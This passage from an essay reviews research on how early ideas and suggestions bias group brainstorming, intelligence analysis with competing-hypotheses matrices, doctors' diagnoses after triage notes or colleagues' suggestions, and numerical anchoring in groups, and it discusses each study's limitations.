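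Measures of novelty are even trickier. Zhou and colleagues' score for an idea works out at 100 divided by the number of ideas in its category. If a category contains 200 ideas, each scores 0.5, and if it contains ten, each scores 10. An ingenious plan for ending cafeteria queues therefore gets the same score as "better food", simply because both are about food. Yet *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, a review of the field, holds that exploring a category deeply tends to make ideas more original. A score based on categories can't detect that kind of originality at all. (Zhou and colleagues found no significant effects on novelty and suspected their scoring rule.)

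Exploring fewer categories therefore doesn't always hurt a group. An airline that already knows its problem is boarding would rather have forty ideas about boarding than two ideas on each of twenty topics. Fixation does the most harm when the group doesn't yet know which category the answer is in. Someone looking for the cause of a fall in sales, for example, won't find a fault in the payment system by coming up with more ideas about page design.

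Groups also seem to be good at combining ideas. Kohn, Paulus and Choi examined this in a 2011 study, which Jarrett (2011) describes in *The much maligned group brainstorm can aid the process of combining ideas*. They put 108 students into groups of three at separate computers and gave them ten minutes to think of improvements to their university, either alone or while seeing each other's ideas. Then everyone received their group's full list and had fifteen minutes to combine the ideas into new ones. Half did this alone, and half could see their teammates' combinations as they appeared.

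People working alone produced more ideas in the first stage and more combinations in the second, but judges rated the combinations from people working together as more useful. Markman (2011), in *Building During Brainstorming*, attributes the more useful combinations to people who had worked together in the first stage, so it isn't entirely clear in which stage working together helped.

In a second study, the students combined ideas from outsiders, with some receiving common ideas and others rare ones. This time the groups sat around a table, wrote each combination on paper and passed it to a neighbour, who rated it. Groups that started with rare ideas produced combinations that judges found more novel and more feasible than those of people working alone. Groups that started with common ideas instead produced combinations with a higher expected impact than those of people working alone. As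 in Nijstad and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of seeing ideas depended on which ideas people saw.

Pitt Chronicle's *Where'd You Get That Great Idea?* reports a study by Chan, Dow and Schunn in which sources of inspiration close to the problem worked better than distant ones. The recipient's ability also matters. In *The effects of individual cognitive ability and idea stimulation on idea-generation performance*, a computer simulated the other group members, and people of high ability who received high-quality ideas performed best.

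Timing may be easier to control than quality. In the first combination study, people who first worked alone were more likely to use their teammates' ideas later. Jarrett suggests that they found those ideas more stimulating because the ideas were new to them. This is one argument for having people work alone before they share ideas. Van Eeckhout, Michinov and Le Rudulier also found, in *Structuring Electronic Brainstorming Tasks to Improve Group Creativity*, that people built more on each other's ideas when the software had them contribute serially than when they contributed freely.

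### Earlier entries in idea contests

People risk following the ideas they see, but in a contest they have a reason to avoid them. Companies often run open online contests where anyone can submit a new product idea and read everyone else's. A late entrant may find hundreds of ideas already there and has to come up with something different to win.

Researchers ran a field experiment on one such platform, Atizo, across six contests with 540 participants. Each person saw either two or ten earlier ideas before submitting. The companies rated the entries for originality, and marketing experts rated them for usefulness. Based on the average of the two ratings, on a seven-point scale, the best ideas from people who had seen ten ideas scored slightly lower (3.38) than those from people who had seen two (3.53).

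The same researchers then asked 400 people online for unusual uses for a brick, after showing them five or fifty earlier suggestions. Some participants learned that they were competing against these suggestions, and their best ideas were worse if they saw fifty rather than five. Others learned that the suggestions were just examples, and seeing fifty led them to produce more ideas without making their best ones worse. The researchers drew the fifty at random from a hundred different suggestions, so they were probably much more varied than Kohn and Smith's twenty, which may be why they stimulated people.

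Ordinary fixation doesn't explain this pattern well. People copied more when they saw fifty suggestions, but they copied about as much whether or not they were competing, and only the competitors' best ideas got worse. The researchers think the competitors felt constrained. Those who saw more rival ideas agreed more strongly that, for example, they didn't feel free to express their own.

To check this, the researchers changed the instructions for 984 new participants, who were all competing and not allowed to copy. They told some that the ban on copying meant they could not express their ideas freely, and others that, apart from the ban, they could express themselves however they liked. With the first instruction, seeing fifty rival ideas instead of five raised the average feeling of constraint from 2.6 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale, and the best ideas got worse. With the second, the feeling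 rose only from 2.0 to 2.4, and the best ideas got slightly better. Thousands of possible uses for a brick remained in both cases, but the wording of the instructions changed how constrained people felt.

A further experiment with 1,000 people compared three, ten and a hundred rival ideas. The best ideas got worse as the number of rival ideas rose, with most of the decline between three and ten. That decline was larger for people who rated themselves as experts than for novices. Experts may rely on solutions they already know, which are the most likely to be taken.

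Finally, the researchers built their own contest website and tried three ways of displaying earlier entries to 828 participants. One version listed every idea, another showed each visitor four ideas chosen at random, and in the third a moderator sorted similar ideas into coloured groups as they came in. The average rating of people's best ideas was 4.36 with the full list, 4.49 with four ideas and 4.62 with the groups. Grouping similar ideas, such as twelve proposals for cheaper coffee, makes them less daunting and lets visitors see which topics nobody has touched. However, the two raters agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, so the order of the three displays is less certain than it looks from the averages.

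## Analysts who share a starting belief: the CACHE experiment

Brainstormers can list every idea they have, but an intelligence analyst has to work out which explanation is true. The evidence is often plentiful and contradictory. Several people may share the work, each reading some of the documents and telling the others what seems important. Even if they all know every rival explanation, an early belief can affect how much weight they give to what they read next.

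Professional analysts can also favour evidence for what they already believe, which is called confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes a 1989 experiment in which pairs of army intelligence analysts judged which of three routes an enemy would take. The pairs then received 45 reports in three batches. Each batch contained three reports supporting each of the two most likely routes, and nine neutral ones. Whichever route a pair had picked, they were generally confident in it and tended to grow more so. The analysts usually recognized contrary reports as contrary, but gave them less weight than supporting ones and sometimes took them for enemy deception.

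### A matrix for rival explanations

Richards Heuer, who wrote about the mental errors of intelligence analysts, proposed a remedy called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. American and British government handbooks recommend it. The analyst writes the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She then takes one piece of evidence at a time and rates how well it fits every hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Next she removes any evidence that fits all the hypotheses about equally well and adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. Finally, she checks whether her conclusion depends on a few doubtful items and lists future observations that would support or undermine it.

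At the online shop with the falling sales, the table might look like this, with invented ratings:

| Evidence | The new checkout page confuses people | The payment system rejects good cards | A competitor is holding a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales fell in the week after the redesign | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sales also fell in the phone app, which has the old page | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Customers complain of declined cards | 0 | 2 | 0 |
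| More customers leave at the last step of the purchase | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| The payment company says its system is working | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−2** | **−1** |

The table helps most in the second row, where a colleague who is convinced that the new page is to blame has to write down how well app sales fit her theory. Without the table, she might never think about the app, or might decide that app sales are a separate problem. The table also lets her cross out the first row, which had seemed to be evidence against the new page but fits the other two explanations just as well.

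The scoring is odder, because the competitor's sale ranks first mainly for having so little evidence for or against it. If positive ratings counted too, the payment fault would lead with 3 points, compared with 0 for the competitor's sale and −1 for the page. Heuer concentrated on contrary evidence because a fact that supports one's favourite theory may support its rivals equally well. But the analyst has already removed such facts before she adds up the scores.

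### The explosion on the USS *Iowa*

Convertino, Billman and colleagues (2008) used this method in *The CACHE Study* to test whether teammates correct or strengthen each other's early beliefs. The software, CACHE (Collaborative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Environment), gave each person her own matrix, a view of her teammates' matrices, a chat window, and a feed that reported when teammates added evidence or rated it differently from her.

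The 27 participants were mostly university students, and none was an experienced analyst. They investigated the 1989 explosion that killed 47 sailors in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa*. The three possible causes were that the crew rammed the bags of powder too hard into the gun, that friction caused a spark, or that a suicidal sailor planted a device.

The researchers assembled 80 pieces of evidence and divided them into four batches of 20. Each of the three causes had 11 pieces supporting it and five against it, and the remaining 32 pieces were neutral. Someone who weighed all the evidence fairly should have given each cause a probability of about 33 percent.

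To create a starting belief, the researchers assigned each person a cause and had her play an expert from an agency that favoured it. They also ordered the evidence so that four of the first five items she read strongly supported her assigned cause and the fifth was neutral. Halfway through, she had received nine of the 11 items supporting her cause, but only six of the 11 for each rival. The last two batches supplied the remaining items, so each cause ended with 11.

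Everyone analysed the first batch alone. Nine people then continued alone, while the other 18 worked in teams of three. Three of these teams were mixed, with each member starting from a different cause, and three were like-minded. For each remaining batch, team members worked separately for five minutes and could then communicate online for about 15 minutes, but they did not have to agree. After every batch, each person divided 100 points among the three causes according to how likely they thought each one was.

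| | Average belief in the assigned cause after the first batch | After the last batch |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 62% | 41% |
| Mixed teams | 56% | 47% |
| Like-minded teams | 57% | 72% |

The first column already shows a bias. After the first batch, everyone had received four items in favour of each cause and none against any, but people gave their assigned cause well over a third of the points. This bias must come from the assigned role, the order of the evidence, or both, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

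As the evidence evened out, the amount by which people's belief exceeded 33 percent fell by nearly three quarters among those working alone and by about two fifths among those in mixed teams. Convertino and colleagues describe both drops as strong debiasing, and neither final figure differed significantly from 33 percent. But with nine people in each condition, a significance test could miss even a fairly large bias.

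Members of the like-minded teams received the same 80 items as everyone else. The later items should have reduced their confidence, but it increased.

### What like-minded teammates did to each other

The harm came when people with the same starting belief were in contact. People working alone had been given the same starting beliefs in the same way, but their confidence fell, so a shared belief was not enough to cause the harm.

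Contact seems to have reduced how much evidence people considered. Together, the members of a like-minded team entered an average of 84 percent of the relevant evidence in at least one of their matrices. For nominal groups of three people with the same starting belief, the figure was 97 percent, the same as for mixed teams. Computer logs show that members of like-minded teams also opened fewer items, about 35 on average, compared with about 46 for the six members of mixed teams whose logs survived. These comparisons involve too few teams to be more than suggestive.

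Everyone filled in their matrices selectively, entering 79 percent of the evidence that supported their assigned cause and 64 percent of the evidence that supported its rivals. Like-minded teams were not significantly more selective than the others, but they exaggerated the importance of the supporting evidence more. The software also combined each person's ratings into a score for her assigned cause, without using her final estimate. The average score was 6.75 in like-minded teams, 3.67 in mixed teams and −1.33 among people working alone. So the bias was already present in people's ratings of individual items, before they tried to draw a conclusion.

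A team member's two colleagues shared her view because the researchers had given all three the same role and the same evidence in the same order. If she counted their agreement as further support, she was counting the same few items three times. Gaining confidence from their agreement would have been reasonable if they had reached the view independently.

Mixed teams could not make this mistake so easily, and their members found the feed of teammates' activity much more useful. But their final beliefs were no closer to the balanced answer than those of people who worked alone. Working together also took time. Eight of the 18 people in teams complained unprompted of time pressure, and none of the nine who worked alone did.

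The experiment had only three like-minded teams, so one very stubborn team could have greatly changed the average. The main significance test also treats the 27 people as independent, which teammates are not. An earlier study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, from 2000, gives the result some support. It found that face-to-face groups whose members began with the same opinion were more biased in choosing what to read than groups whose members disagreed. Their task was simpler, though, with two options and ten statements.

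The experiment also does not test who speaks first. The researchers induced everyone's beliefs before anybody could communicate and varied only the mix, so the experiment is only indirectly relevant to an opening remark. If the first speaker at the shop persuades both colleagues that the checkout page is to blame, the three become a like-minded team and may then treat the complaints about declined cards as a minor detail. However, the students had a role to play and four strong pieces of evidence, and a single remark may not create as firm a belief.

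Nobody knows for certain what caused the explosion, so the study measures how far people departed from balance, not whether they were right. Because everyone used the matrix, the study cannot show whether the matrix helped. It found that a like-minded team can fill in the matrix together and become more biased.

### Does the matrix protect against an early hypothesis?

The experiment by Cheikes and colleagues at MITRE, a research organization, is a more direct test. The CACHE researchers later adapted its version of the *Iowa* problem. The 24 participants worked alone, and 12 of them had experience as intelligence analysts. Half the participants learned the matrix method and rated each item of evidence as they read it. The others read the evidence and filled in a matrix only at the end, for comparison.

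The 60 items arrived in four rounds of 15. The first two rounds favoured the ramming and suicide theories, but by the end friction had the best ratio of supporting to contrary evidence, in the researchers' opinion. If the matrix frees people from an early hypothesis, those who used it should have moved towards friction.

Their average confidence in friction rose from 23 to 32 percent, while the other group's fell from 30 to 29 percent. This difference was not significant, and both groups still ranked ramming first. This may be partly because the participants didn't share the researchers' view of the evidence, which would have given them less reason to change their minds.

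Cheikes and colleagues also found that people who were more confident in a hypothesis gave higher ratings to the next round of evidence for it. The average correlation was 0.28 among people using the matrix and 0.36 among the rest, again not a significant difference. People hardly ever mistook contrary evidence for support. They mostly agreed on whether an item supported or contradicted a hypothesis, but gave it more weight if it supported what they already thought.

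The matrix appeared to help the people without analysis experience, whose correlation was 0.19 with the matrix and 0.77 without it. The experienced analysts showed no improvement, with a correlation of 0.30 with the matrix and 0.18 without it. I am wary of the first result because it compares seven people with five, and the researchers had not planned to study experience when they recruited participants.

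Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method in a later experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, who were randomly assigned to learn it either before or after solving a problem. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's size and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in it. Applying Bayes' rule to these figures gives the Conda tribe as the most likely answer, with a probability of 46 percent.

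Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36 percent) chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33 percent). Only three trained analysts used the sizes of the tribes, which the method doesn't include, compared with 13 untrained ones. Only five trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the contrary evidence. Most of the others also counted the supporting evidence, which Dhami and colleagues consider the better strategy because it discards less information.

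Nine of the 25 trained analysts also reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. All 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning the researchers could check reached conclusions consistent with that reasoning. However, 14 of the untrained analysts drew nearly the same table on their own, so the comparison is not strictly between using a matrix and not using one.

The same 50 analysts also estimated the probability of each tribe. The four estimates should add up to 100 percent, but they averaged 177 percent among the trained analysts and 154 percent among the rest. Individual estimates were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points with training and 21 without, compared with 33 for numbers picked at random. Neither difference between the groups was significant, but the analysts without training did better on both measures. Training made analysts much better at recognizing which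 characteristics were informative, but the trained analysts who were best at this were no more accurate than the others.

These results give little reason to expect better answers from the matrix, but they are less informative about early hypotheses, because the analysts received all the evidence at once and nobody had tried to make them favour a particular tribe. The small MITRE experiment remains the closest test of whether the matrix protects against early hypotheses, and it found no reliable protection.

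All three experiments also supplied the hypotheses, and the CACHE software did not let people add a column for a new one. But the colleagues at the shop went wrong earlier, when coming up with hypotheses, because they thought only of faults in the checkout page. If they had put those faults at the top of a matrix, they could have rated every piece of evidence fairly and still missed the payment fault.

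### Taking over someone else's analysis

An analyst who takes over a half-finished case sees a colleague's ideas before forming her own. His notes may not explain how he reached those ideas. *Supporting Handoff in Asynchronous Collaborative Sensemaking Using Knowledge-Transfer Graphs* tries to solve this problem by letting her replay his investigation. Knowing more about how he reached his ideas could help her find his mistakes, or it could lead her to repeat them.

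In *The Influence of Visual Provenance Representations on Strategies in a Collaborative Hand-off*, Block, Esmaeili and colleagues (2022) gave 36 students half an hour to continue another analyst's investigation into whether arms dealers had spread a disease. Of the 103 documents, 16 were relevant. The researchers had staged the earlier analyst's work, in which he opened 15 documents and reached a partly correct conclusion. Every student received his note. A third of them also saw which countries he had read most about, and another third saw a step-by-step history of his searches and highlights.

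Students with the history opened a median of 28.5 documents, compared with 41.5 for those with only the note, and a significantly smaller share of the documents they opened were ones the previous analyst had not opened. This was mainly because they explored less beyond his documents, perhaps because the history took time to study. They did not open significantly more of the documents he had opened. Students who saw the list of countries did not differ significantly from those with only the note.

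The narrower search did not produce detectably worse reports, but the reports varied so much that a difference would have been hard to find. The experiment also can't show how the note affected the students' thinking, because all of them read it. Testing that would require another group that started the case without the note.

Telling people to be sceptical of a colleague's work may not be enough. Kang, Kane and Kiesler (2018), in *Inaccuracy Blindness in Collaboration Persists, even with an Evaluation Prompt*, studied people's tendency to accept a collaborator's poor information at face value. Their participants played detectives looking for a serial killer, and a prompt encouraged them to evaluate the information they received. The prompt partly worked in a first experiment, but participants in a larger one were still misled.

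Changing what people see may work better. In *Effects of Sensemaking Translucence on Distributed Collaborative Analysis* (2016), Goyal and Fussell had 20 pairs of students solve a similar case, with about 40 potential suspects and the documents split between the partners. All the pairs could chat and share notes, and half also had a window for listing hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, and a row of figures representing suspects. Each figure darkened as the partners mentioned that suspect's name. Blank figures beside the named ones were a reminder that there might be suspects nobody had mentioned yet.

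With these additions, 75 percent of participants named the killer, compared with 30 percent of those without them. That is a large difference for such a simple display, and the blank figures address what a matrix with fixed columns leaves out. But the pairs received both additions together, so it is unclear whether one or both helped. Participants with the additions rated their workspace as less useful than the others rated theirs, and some ignored the figures because there were too many.

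Participants also used the hypothesis window differently from how Goyal and Fussell had intended. Many filled it in only towards the end, once they had more or less reached a conclusion, and most were reluctant to enter evidence against a hypothesis they had settled on with their partner. One participant said she hadn't challenged her partner's hypothesis because she didn't know enough about his cases.

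## Doctors who read a suggested diagnosis first

Colleagues who discuss a case can question each other's hypotheses, but hospital staff often pass theirs on in writing. When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a nurse asks what is wrong and types a short reason for the visit, which the doctor can read before meeting the patient. That note is the first contribution to the diagnosis, even if the nurse and doctor never discuss the case.

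### Three letters in a triage note

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined what doctors did when that note named a disease. They used records of 108,019 visits between 2011 and 2018 to 104 facilities of Veterans Affairs, the US health system for military veterans. All the patients had congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, and had come in short of breath. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can be fatal.

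Most notes gave only the symptom. In 4.1 percent of visits, the note also mentioned heart failure, for example as "SOB/CHF". Every patient already had that diagnosis on record, so the mention added little information about the patient's history, but it suggested that heart failure was the reason for the visit.

| | Heart failure in the note | Not in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
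| Average time from arrival to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Doctor ordered a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days of the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors tested about a third fewer patients for a clot, and took 15.5 minutes longer to test the ones they did. They ordered the blood test for heart failure more often, so they weren't simply doing less for these patients. These figures allow for differences in the patients' age and medical history, and in effect compare patients who saw the same doctor.

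### Were the patients different?

Patients whose nurses wrote "CHF" (congestive heart failure) in the note differed from the others in other ways too. Forty-four percent had been hospitalized for heart failure in the previous year, compared with about a quarter of the others. They also had fewer warning signs of a clot. Fourteen percent had a heart rate above 100, compared with 21 percent of the others, and fewer had recently had cancer. A doctor who had never seen the note might sensibly have tested them less for a clot.

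Adjusting for these differences only reduced the gap in testing from 5.2 to 4.6 percentage points. But the data leave out things a doctor can see, such as signs of a clot in the leg, or swelling in both legs that might suggest heart failure. The nurse may also have known a patient kept coming back with the same problem.

Ly and colleagues checked how many patients turned out to have a clot. If patients with heart failure in the note had been at lower risk, a smaller share of them should have received that diagnosis in the following month. Leaving out patients with an earlier clot, the researchers counted 43 diagnoses in 4,219 visits with heart failure in the note (1.0 percent) and 1,081 in 97,699 visits without it (1.1 percent). But emergency department doctors had found only two of the 43 clots, compared with 231 of the 1,081. The two groups seem to have had about the same risk, but the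 patients with heart failure in the note were tested less and diagnosed later.

This is a good check, but it leaves some doubt because the evidence for later diagnosis rests on very few people. Emergency doctors found two clots and would have found about ten at the other group's rate. That gap is hard to attribute to chance, though it amounts to only eight patients.

The 30-day rate is also imprecise. After adjustment, the data are compatible with anything from a risk about a fifth lower to a risk a third higher when the note mentioned heart failure. A risk a fifth lower would justify part of the drop in testing.

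Another assumption is that a clot found within 30 days was already there during the visit. Even among patients whose notes didn't mention heart failure, nearly four fifths of the clot diagnoses came after the patient had left the emergency department, and some of those clots may have been new. If patients with worse heart failure were more prone to new clots, the totals could match even though fewer of these patients had arrived with one. Missed clots would have the opposite effect, because doctors who test less find fewer clots.

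Finally, the patient may have influenced the doctor directly. Someone who tells the nurse "it's my heart again" will probably tell the doctor too. In that case the patient made the first contribution, and changing the note would help little. Ly and colleagues can't rule this out. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) discusses an experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues in which diagnoses suggested by patients significantly influenced doctors' decisions.

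In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* (2023), a reply to two critics, Ly and Song agreed that controlled experiments would be useful.

### Planting a wrong diagnosis

Misleading doctors about real patients would be unethical, so Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, used a mannequin that breathed, had a pulse and spoke with the voice of a doctor in another room. Each of 156 medical students played an emergency doctor and examined this patient, who was having a heart attack. When asked why he had come, the patient said he had phoned his family doctor, who sent him to hospital. In one version the family doctor had said only that it was an emergency, in another he had correctly suspected a heart attack, and in the third he had wrongly suspected a lung clot.

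The rest of the script was the same for everyone. Students had four minutes, and those who heard the wrong diagnosis got an extra minute to check it.

With no suggestion, 48 of 52 students recognized the heart attack, compared with 49 of 52 given the correct diagnosis and only 14 of 52 given the wrong one. Of those given the wrong diagnosis, 31 said that the patient had a lung clot.

The researchers then tried the wrong suggestion on physicians, most of whom had graduated at least five years earlier. Fifteen of the 23 given the suggestion got the diagnosis right, compared with 20 of 21 given no suggestion. The physicians' trial stopped early because the difference had crossed a preset threshold, and stopping then tends to exaggerate an effect. Still, experience seems to have helped the physicians without fully protecting them from the wrong suggestion.

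The suggestion also changed the students' testing and treatment. Of those who heard "lung clot", 22 ordered a blood test for clots and four gave nitroglycerin, a heart drug. Of those who heard no suggestion, none ordered the test and 25 gave the drug. Similarly, doctors in the emergency departments tested more for the disease in the note and less for the other one. Among the students, though, differences between patients cannot explain the result.

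Giving a family doctor's opinion some weight is not bias, because the opinion is evidence. But this doctor had only spoken to the patient by phone, and the patient's answers pointed clearly to a heart problem. The pain was pressing, spread to his left elbow and neck, and did not change when he breathed. Students who asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread were more likely to get the diagnosis right. Those who had listed these symptoms in a questionnaire beforehand were no more likely to ask. They also hardly checked the family doctor's suggestion of a lung clot, typically asking one question about its symptoms or risk factors.

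### Reading the evidence and missing it

Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024), in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, tracked the eyes of 19 hospital residents in Rotterdam as they diagnosed 12 written cases. Each case came with a suggested diagnosis, supposedly from a colleague, which was correct in half the cases. Residents were right 57 percent of the time after a correct suggestion and 20 percent after a wrong one. The experiment had no cases without a suggestion, so it can't show how much of that gap came from correct suggestions helping and how much from wrong ones hurting.

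Residents who accepted a wrong suggestion still looked at the passages that supported the right answer, for 3.9 seconds on average, about as long as residents who had the correct suggestion. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion and found the right answer spent 6.3 seconds on these passages, and more time on the case as a whole. The residents who went wrong had apparently seen the contrary evidence without using it, much like the army analysts who recognized contrary reports but gave them too little weight. Looking longer may not prevent the mistake, however, since a resident who has just noticed that something doesn't fit will naturally look again.

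The suggestion appeared on the same screen as the case, at the bottom in the published example. Some residents may therefore have read it last, so the study tested the effect of a colleague's suggestion, but not necessarily that of a first contribution.

An earlier experiment from Rotterdam found no clear effect on accuracy. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (2022), Staal, Speelman and colleagues gave medical interns six referral letters, two each with no suggested diagnosis, a correct one and a wrong one. The 39 interns in the analysis were right 47 percent of the time with no suggestion, 59 percent with a correct one and 56 percent with a wrong one, and the differences in their accuracy scores were not significant.

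But the interns did consider fewer possibilities when a letter suggested a diagnosis. Asked afterwards what else the patient might have, they listed an average of 1.85 alternatives for letters with no suggestion, 1.52 after a correct suggestion and 1.42 after a wrong one. The suggestions apparently narrowed the interns' search without making their diagnoses less accurate. The researchers think inexperienced interns may have resisted wrong suggestions because they reason more deliberately than experienced doctors. That explanation fits poorly with Meyer's trial, where the students did much worse than the physicians. The choice of cases may matter more. With a wrong suggestion, 91 percent of interns recognized heart failure, but only 13 percent recognized a twisted ovary.

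Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan (2025), in *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, also report no effect. They had 34 doctors in South Africa take over a simulated patient under anaesthetic, whose breathing tube then became blocked with mucus. Half read in the handover note that the patient had poorly controlled asthma, which could suggest tightened airways instead, and half read that he had been healthy. The median time to the correct diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups. However, the simulation ended 240 seconds after the patient's oxygen began to fall, so at least half the doctors in each group seem to have run out of time. The task was therefore too difficult to show much about the note's effect. Twelve of the 17 doctors with the neutral note at least considered the right diagnosis, compared with nine of the 17 who read about asthma, but a difference that small could easily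 be due to chance.

### Second opinions

A second opinion is usually meant to catch the first doctor's mistakes, so the second doctor's independence is especially important. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022) tested that independence in specialists who diagnose skin biopsies. According to Healio (2022), 149 of them made 5,322 readings of biopsies from 90 patients. They first diagnosed the biopsies with no information about earlier opinions. More than a year later, they read the same biopsies again, with another specialist's diagnosis provided.

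The dermatopathologists moved towards the other specialist's diagnosis, whether it was more or less severe, and sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. The trend was similar among those who had said earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. Most of them preferred to know the first opinion, so leaving the choice to the second doctor is unlikely to solve the problem. The researchers, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022), advise hiding the first opinion whenever the aim is an independent diagnosis.

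A doctor who takes over a patient mid-treatment can't as easily do without the first doctor's opinion. *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* compares 21,136 emergency visits in Québec City that ended in a hospital stay, about half of which involved a handoff between emergency doctors. Deaths in hospital were 11 percent more common after a handoff, but the data are compatible with anything from 6 percent fewer to 30 percent more. The comparison doesn't show whether the new doctors adopted wrong diagnoses from the first. Some may have adopted one while others caught a mistake, and the two effects could cancel out.

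### What a doctor loses by not knowing

Hiding suggested diagnoses protects doctors from the wrong ones but also deprives them of help from the correct ones. How often a suggestion must be right to be worth reading depends on how well doctors would do without it. In Meyer's trial, the correct suggestion produced one more correct diagnosis among 52 students, and the wrong one produced 34 fewer. At those rates, a suggestion would have to be right 34 times out of 35 for its benefit to equal its harm.

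In the interns' case of the twisted ovary, by contrast, 17 percent got the diagnosis right with no suggestion, 50 percent with the correct one and 13 percent with the wrong one. At those rates, suggestions would leave overall accuracy unchanged if only one in 11 were correct. That figure is very rough, because each percentage comes from 12 to 15 interns, but the contrast makes sense. Students who can already recognize a heart attack gain little from a correct hint, and a wrong hint does little harm to interns who would have missed the twisted ovary anyway.

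The calculation assumes that people respond to a suggestion in the same way however reliable its source is, which may be roughly true. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, residents who had just seen a series of correct suggestions were no more likely than others to accept a wrong one. This result also counts against the idea that doctors treat suggestions purely as evidence, because if they did, a good record should have made them more trusting.

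Suggestions can also save time. Meyer's students typically asked five questions after hearing the correct diagnosis and seven after hearing none, with about equal accuracy. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (2014), Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues found that suggestions made family doctors more accurate in a randomized trial with computer-simulated patients.

Ly and colleagues suggest that triage notes list symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis. This would lose little information, because the patient's heart failure is already in the medical record. But if the note caused the differences they found, leaving out heart failure would have led doctors to test about 200 more patients for clots, and to find about six clots in the emergency department that they instead found later or missed. Ly and colleagues don't know whether finding these clots sooner would have improved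 the patients' health.

A doctor could use a nurse's note and still think independently by examining the patient and writing down a few possible diagnoses before reading it. If the nurse's suspicion matches one of them, that is some confirmation, unless both got the idea from the patient. But the doctor's own first idea can then become the anchor. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* describes an experiment that left the likeliest diagnosis off a list of suggestions. The researchers suspected that family doctors who saw their initial diagnosis on such a list took it as reassurance.

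The skin specialists' trial provides little evidence about this remedy because, although they made their own diagnoses before seeing anyone else's, more than a year passed in between and they had probably forgotten them. Martínez and Martínez propose a more direct test, in which some doctors state their hypotheses before receiving a suggestion and others after. They would also compare real suggestions with irrelevant details, such as the patient's number in the queue, to separate anchoring from confirmation bias. They argue that the two biases need different remedies. A delay or a few alternative diagnoses may be enough to weaken an anchor, but a doctor who is already looking for support for a theory may have to search deliberately for evidence against it.

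## Groups that are given a misleading number

A triage note usually influences one doctor at a time, whereas all the members of a budget committee may see last year's figure at the top of their papers and then discuss it together. The discussion could correct the figure if a member knows why it is wrong, or entrench it if each member drifts towards the figure and then takes the others' similar estimates as confirmation.

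Researchers can measure this framing effect more precisely with numbers than with diagnoses. They give some groups a high number and others a low one, ask them all the same question, and see how far apart the answers are.

### Three heads and one number

Meub and Proeger (2016), in *Are groups 'less behavioral'?*, compared groups with individuals on questions of fact, estimates of probability and valuations of prices. A blog summary of an earlier draft, *Meub and Proeger (2014), Are Groups Less Behavioral?* (2015), describes the set-up. Each group had three members, and the 15 questions included five of each kind. The researchers first asked people the questions without an anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of their answers as the low and high anchors. The anchors were therefore well away from the middle but still plausible. Participants earned between 5 and 15 euros, depending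 partly on how well they guessed.

The researchers measured the pull of the anchors with an index:

(median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The index is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if people repeat them. For Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, it would be (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

In the draft, the index over all 15 questions was 0.52 for individuals and 0.34 for groups. But the groups did better only on the factual questions, and even there the anchors still had some effect. On probabilities and prices, groups and individuals were equally biased.

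A likely reason is that facts are easier to settle. If one of three people knows roughly how long the Danube is, she can tell the other two, and they will probably believe her. Nobody can show the others what a bottle of wine is worth in the same way. Noticing the problem doesn't seem to explain why groups did better, since individuals and groups gave similar answers when the researchers asked whether they had noticed one.

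The comparison slightly favors the groups because it is with individuals rather than nominal groups of three. The results are also less encouraging for committees than they first appear, because a committee can usually look up facts and spends its time estimating how likely a project is to run late or what a building is worth.

### Anchored before the discussion

de Wilde, Ten Velden and De Dreu (2018), in *The anchoring-bias in groups*, tried to find out how an anchor gets into a group's decision. It might distort the conversation, with members mentioning facts that fit the number and leaving out the rest. Or it might shift each member's own preference early on, so that a perfectly fair conversation starts from the wrong place. Across three studies of group decisions, cooperative groups moved towards the anchors. The researchers found evidence that this happened through members' early preferences,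 and none that it happened through a biased exchange of information.

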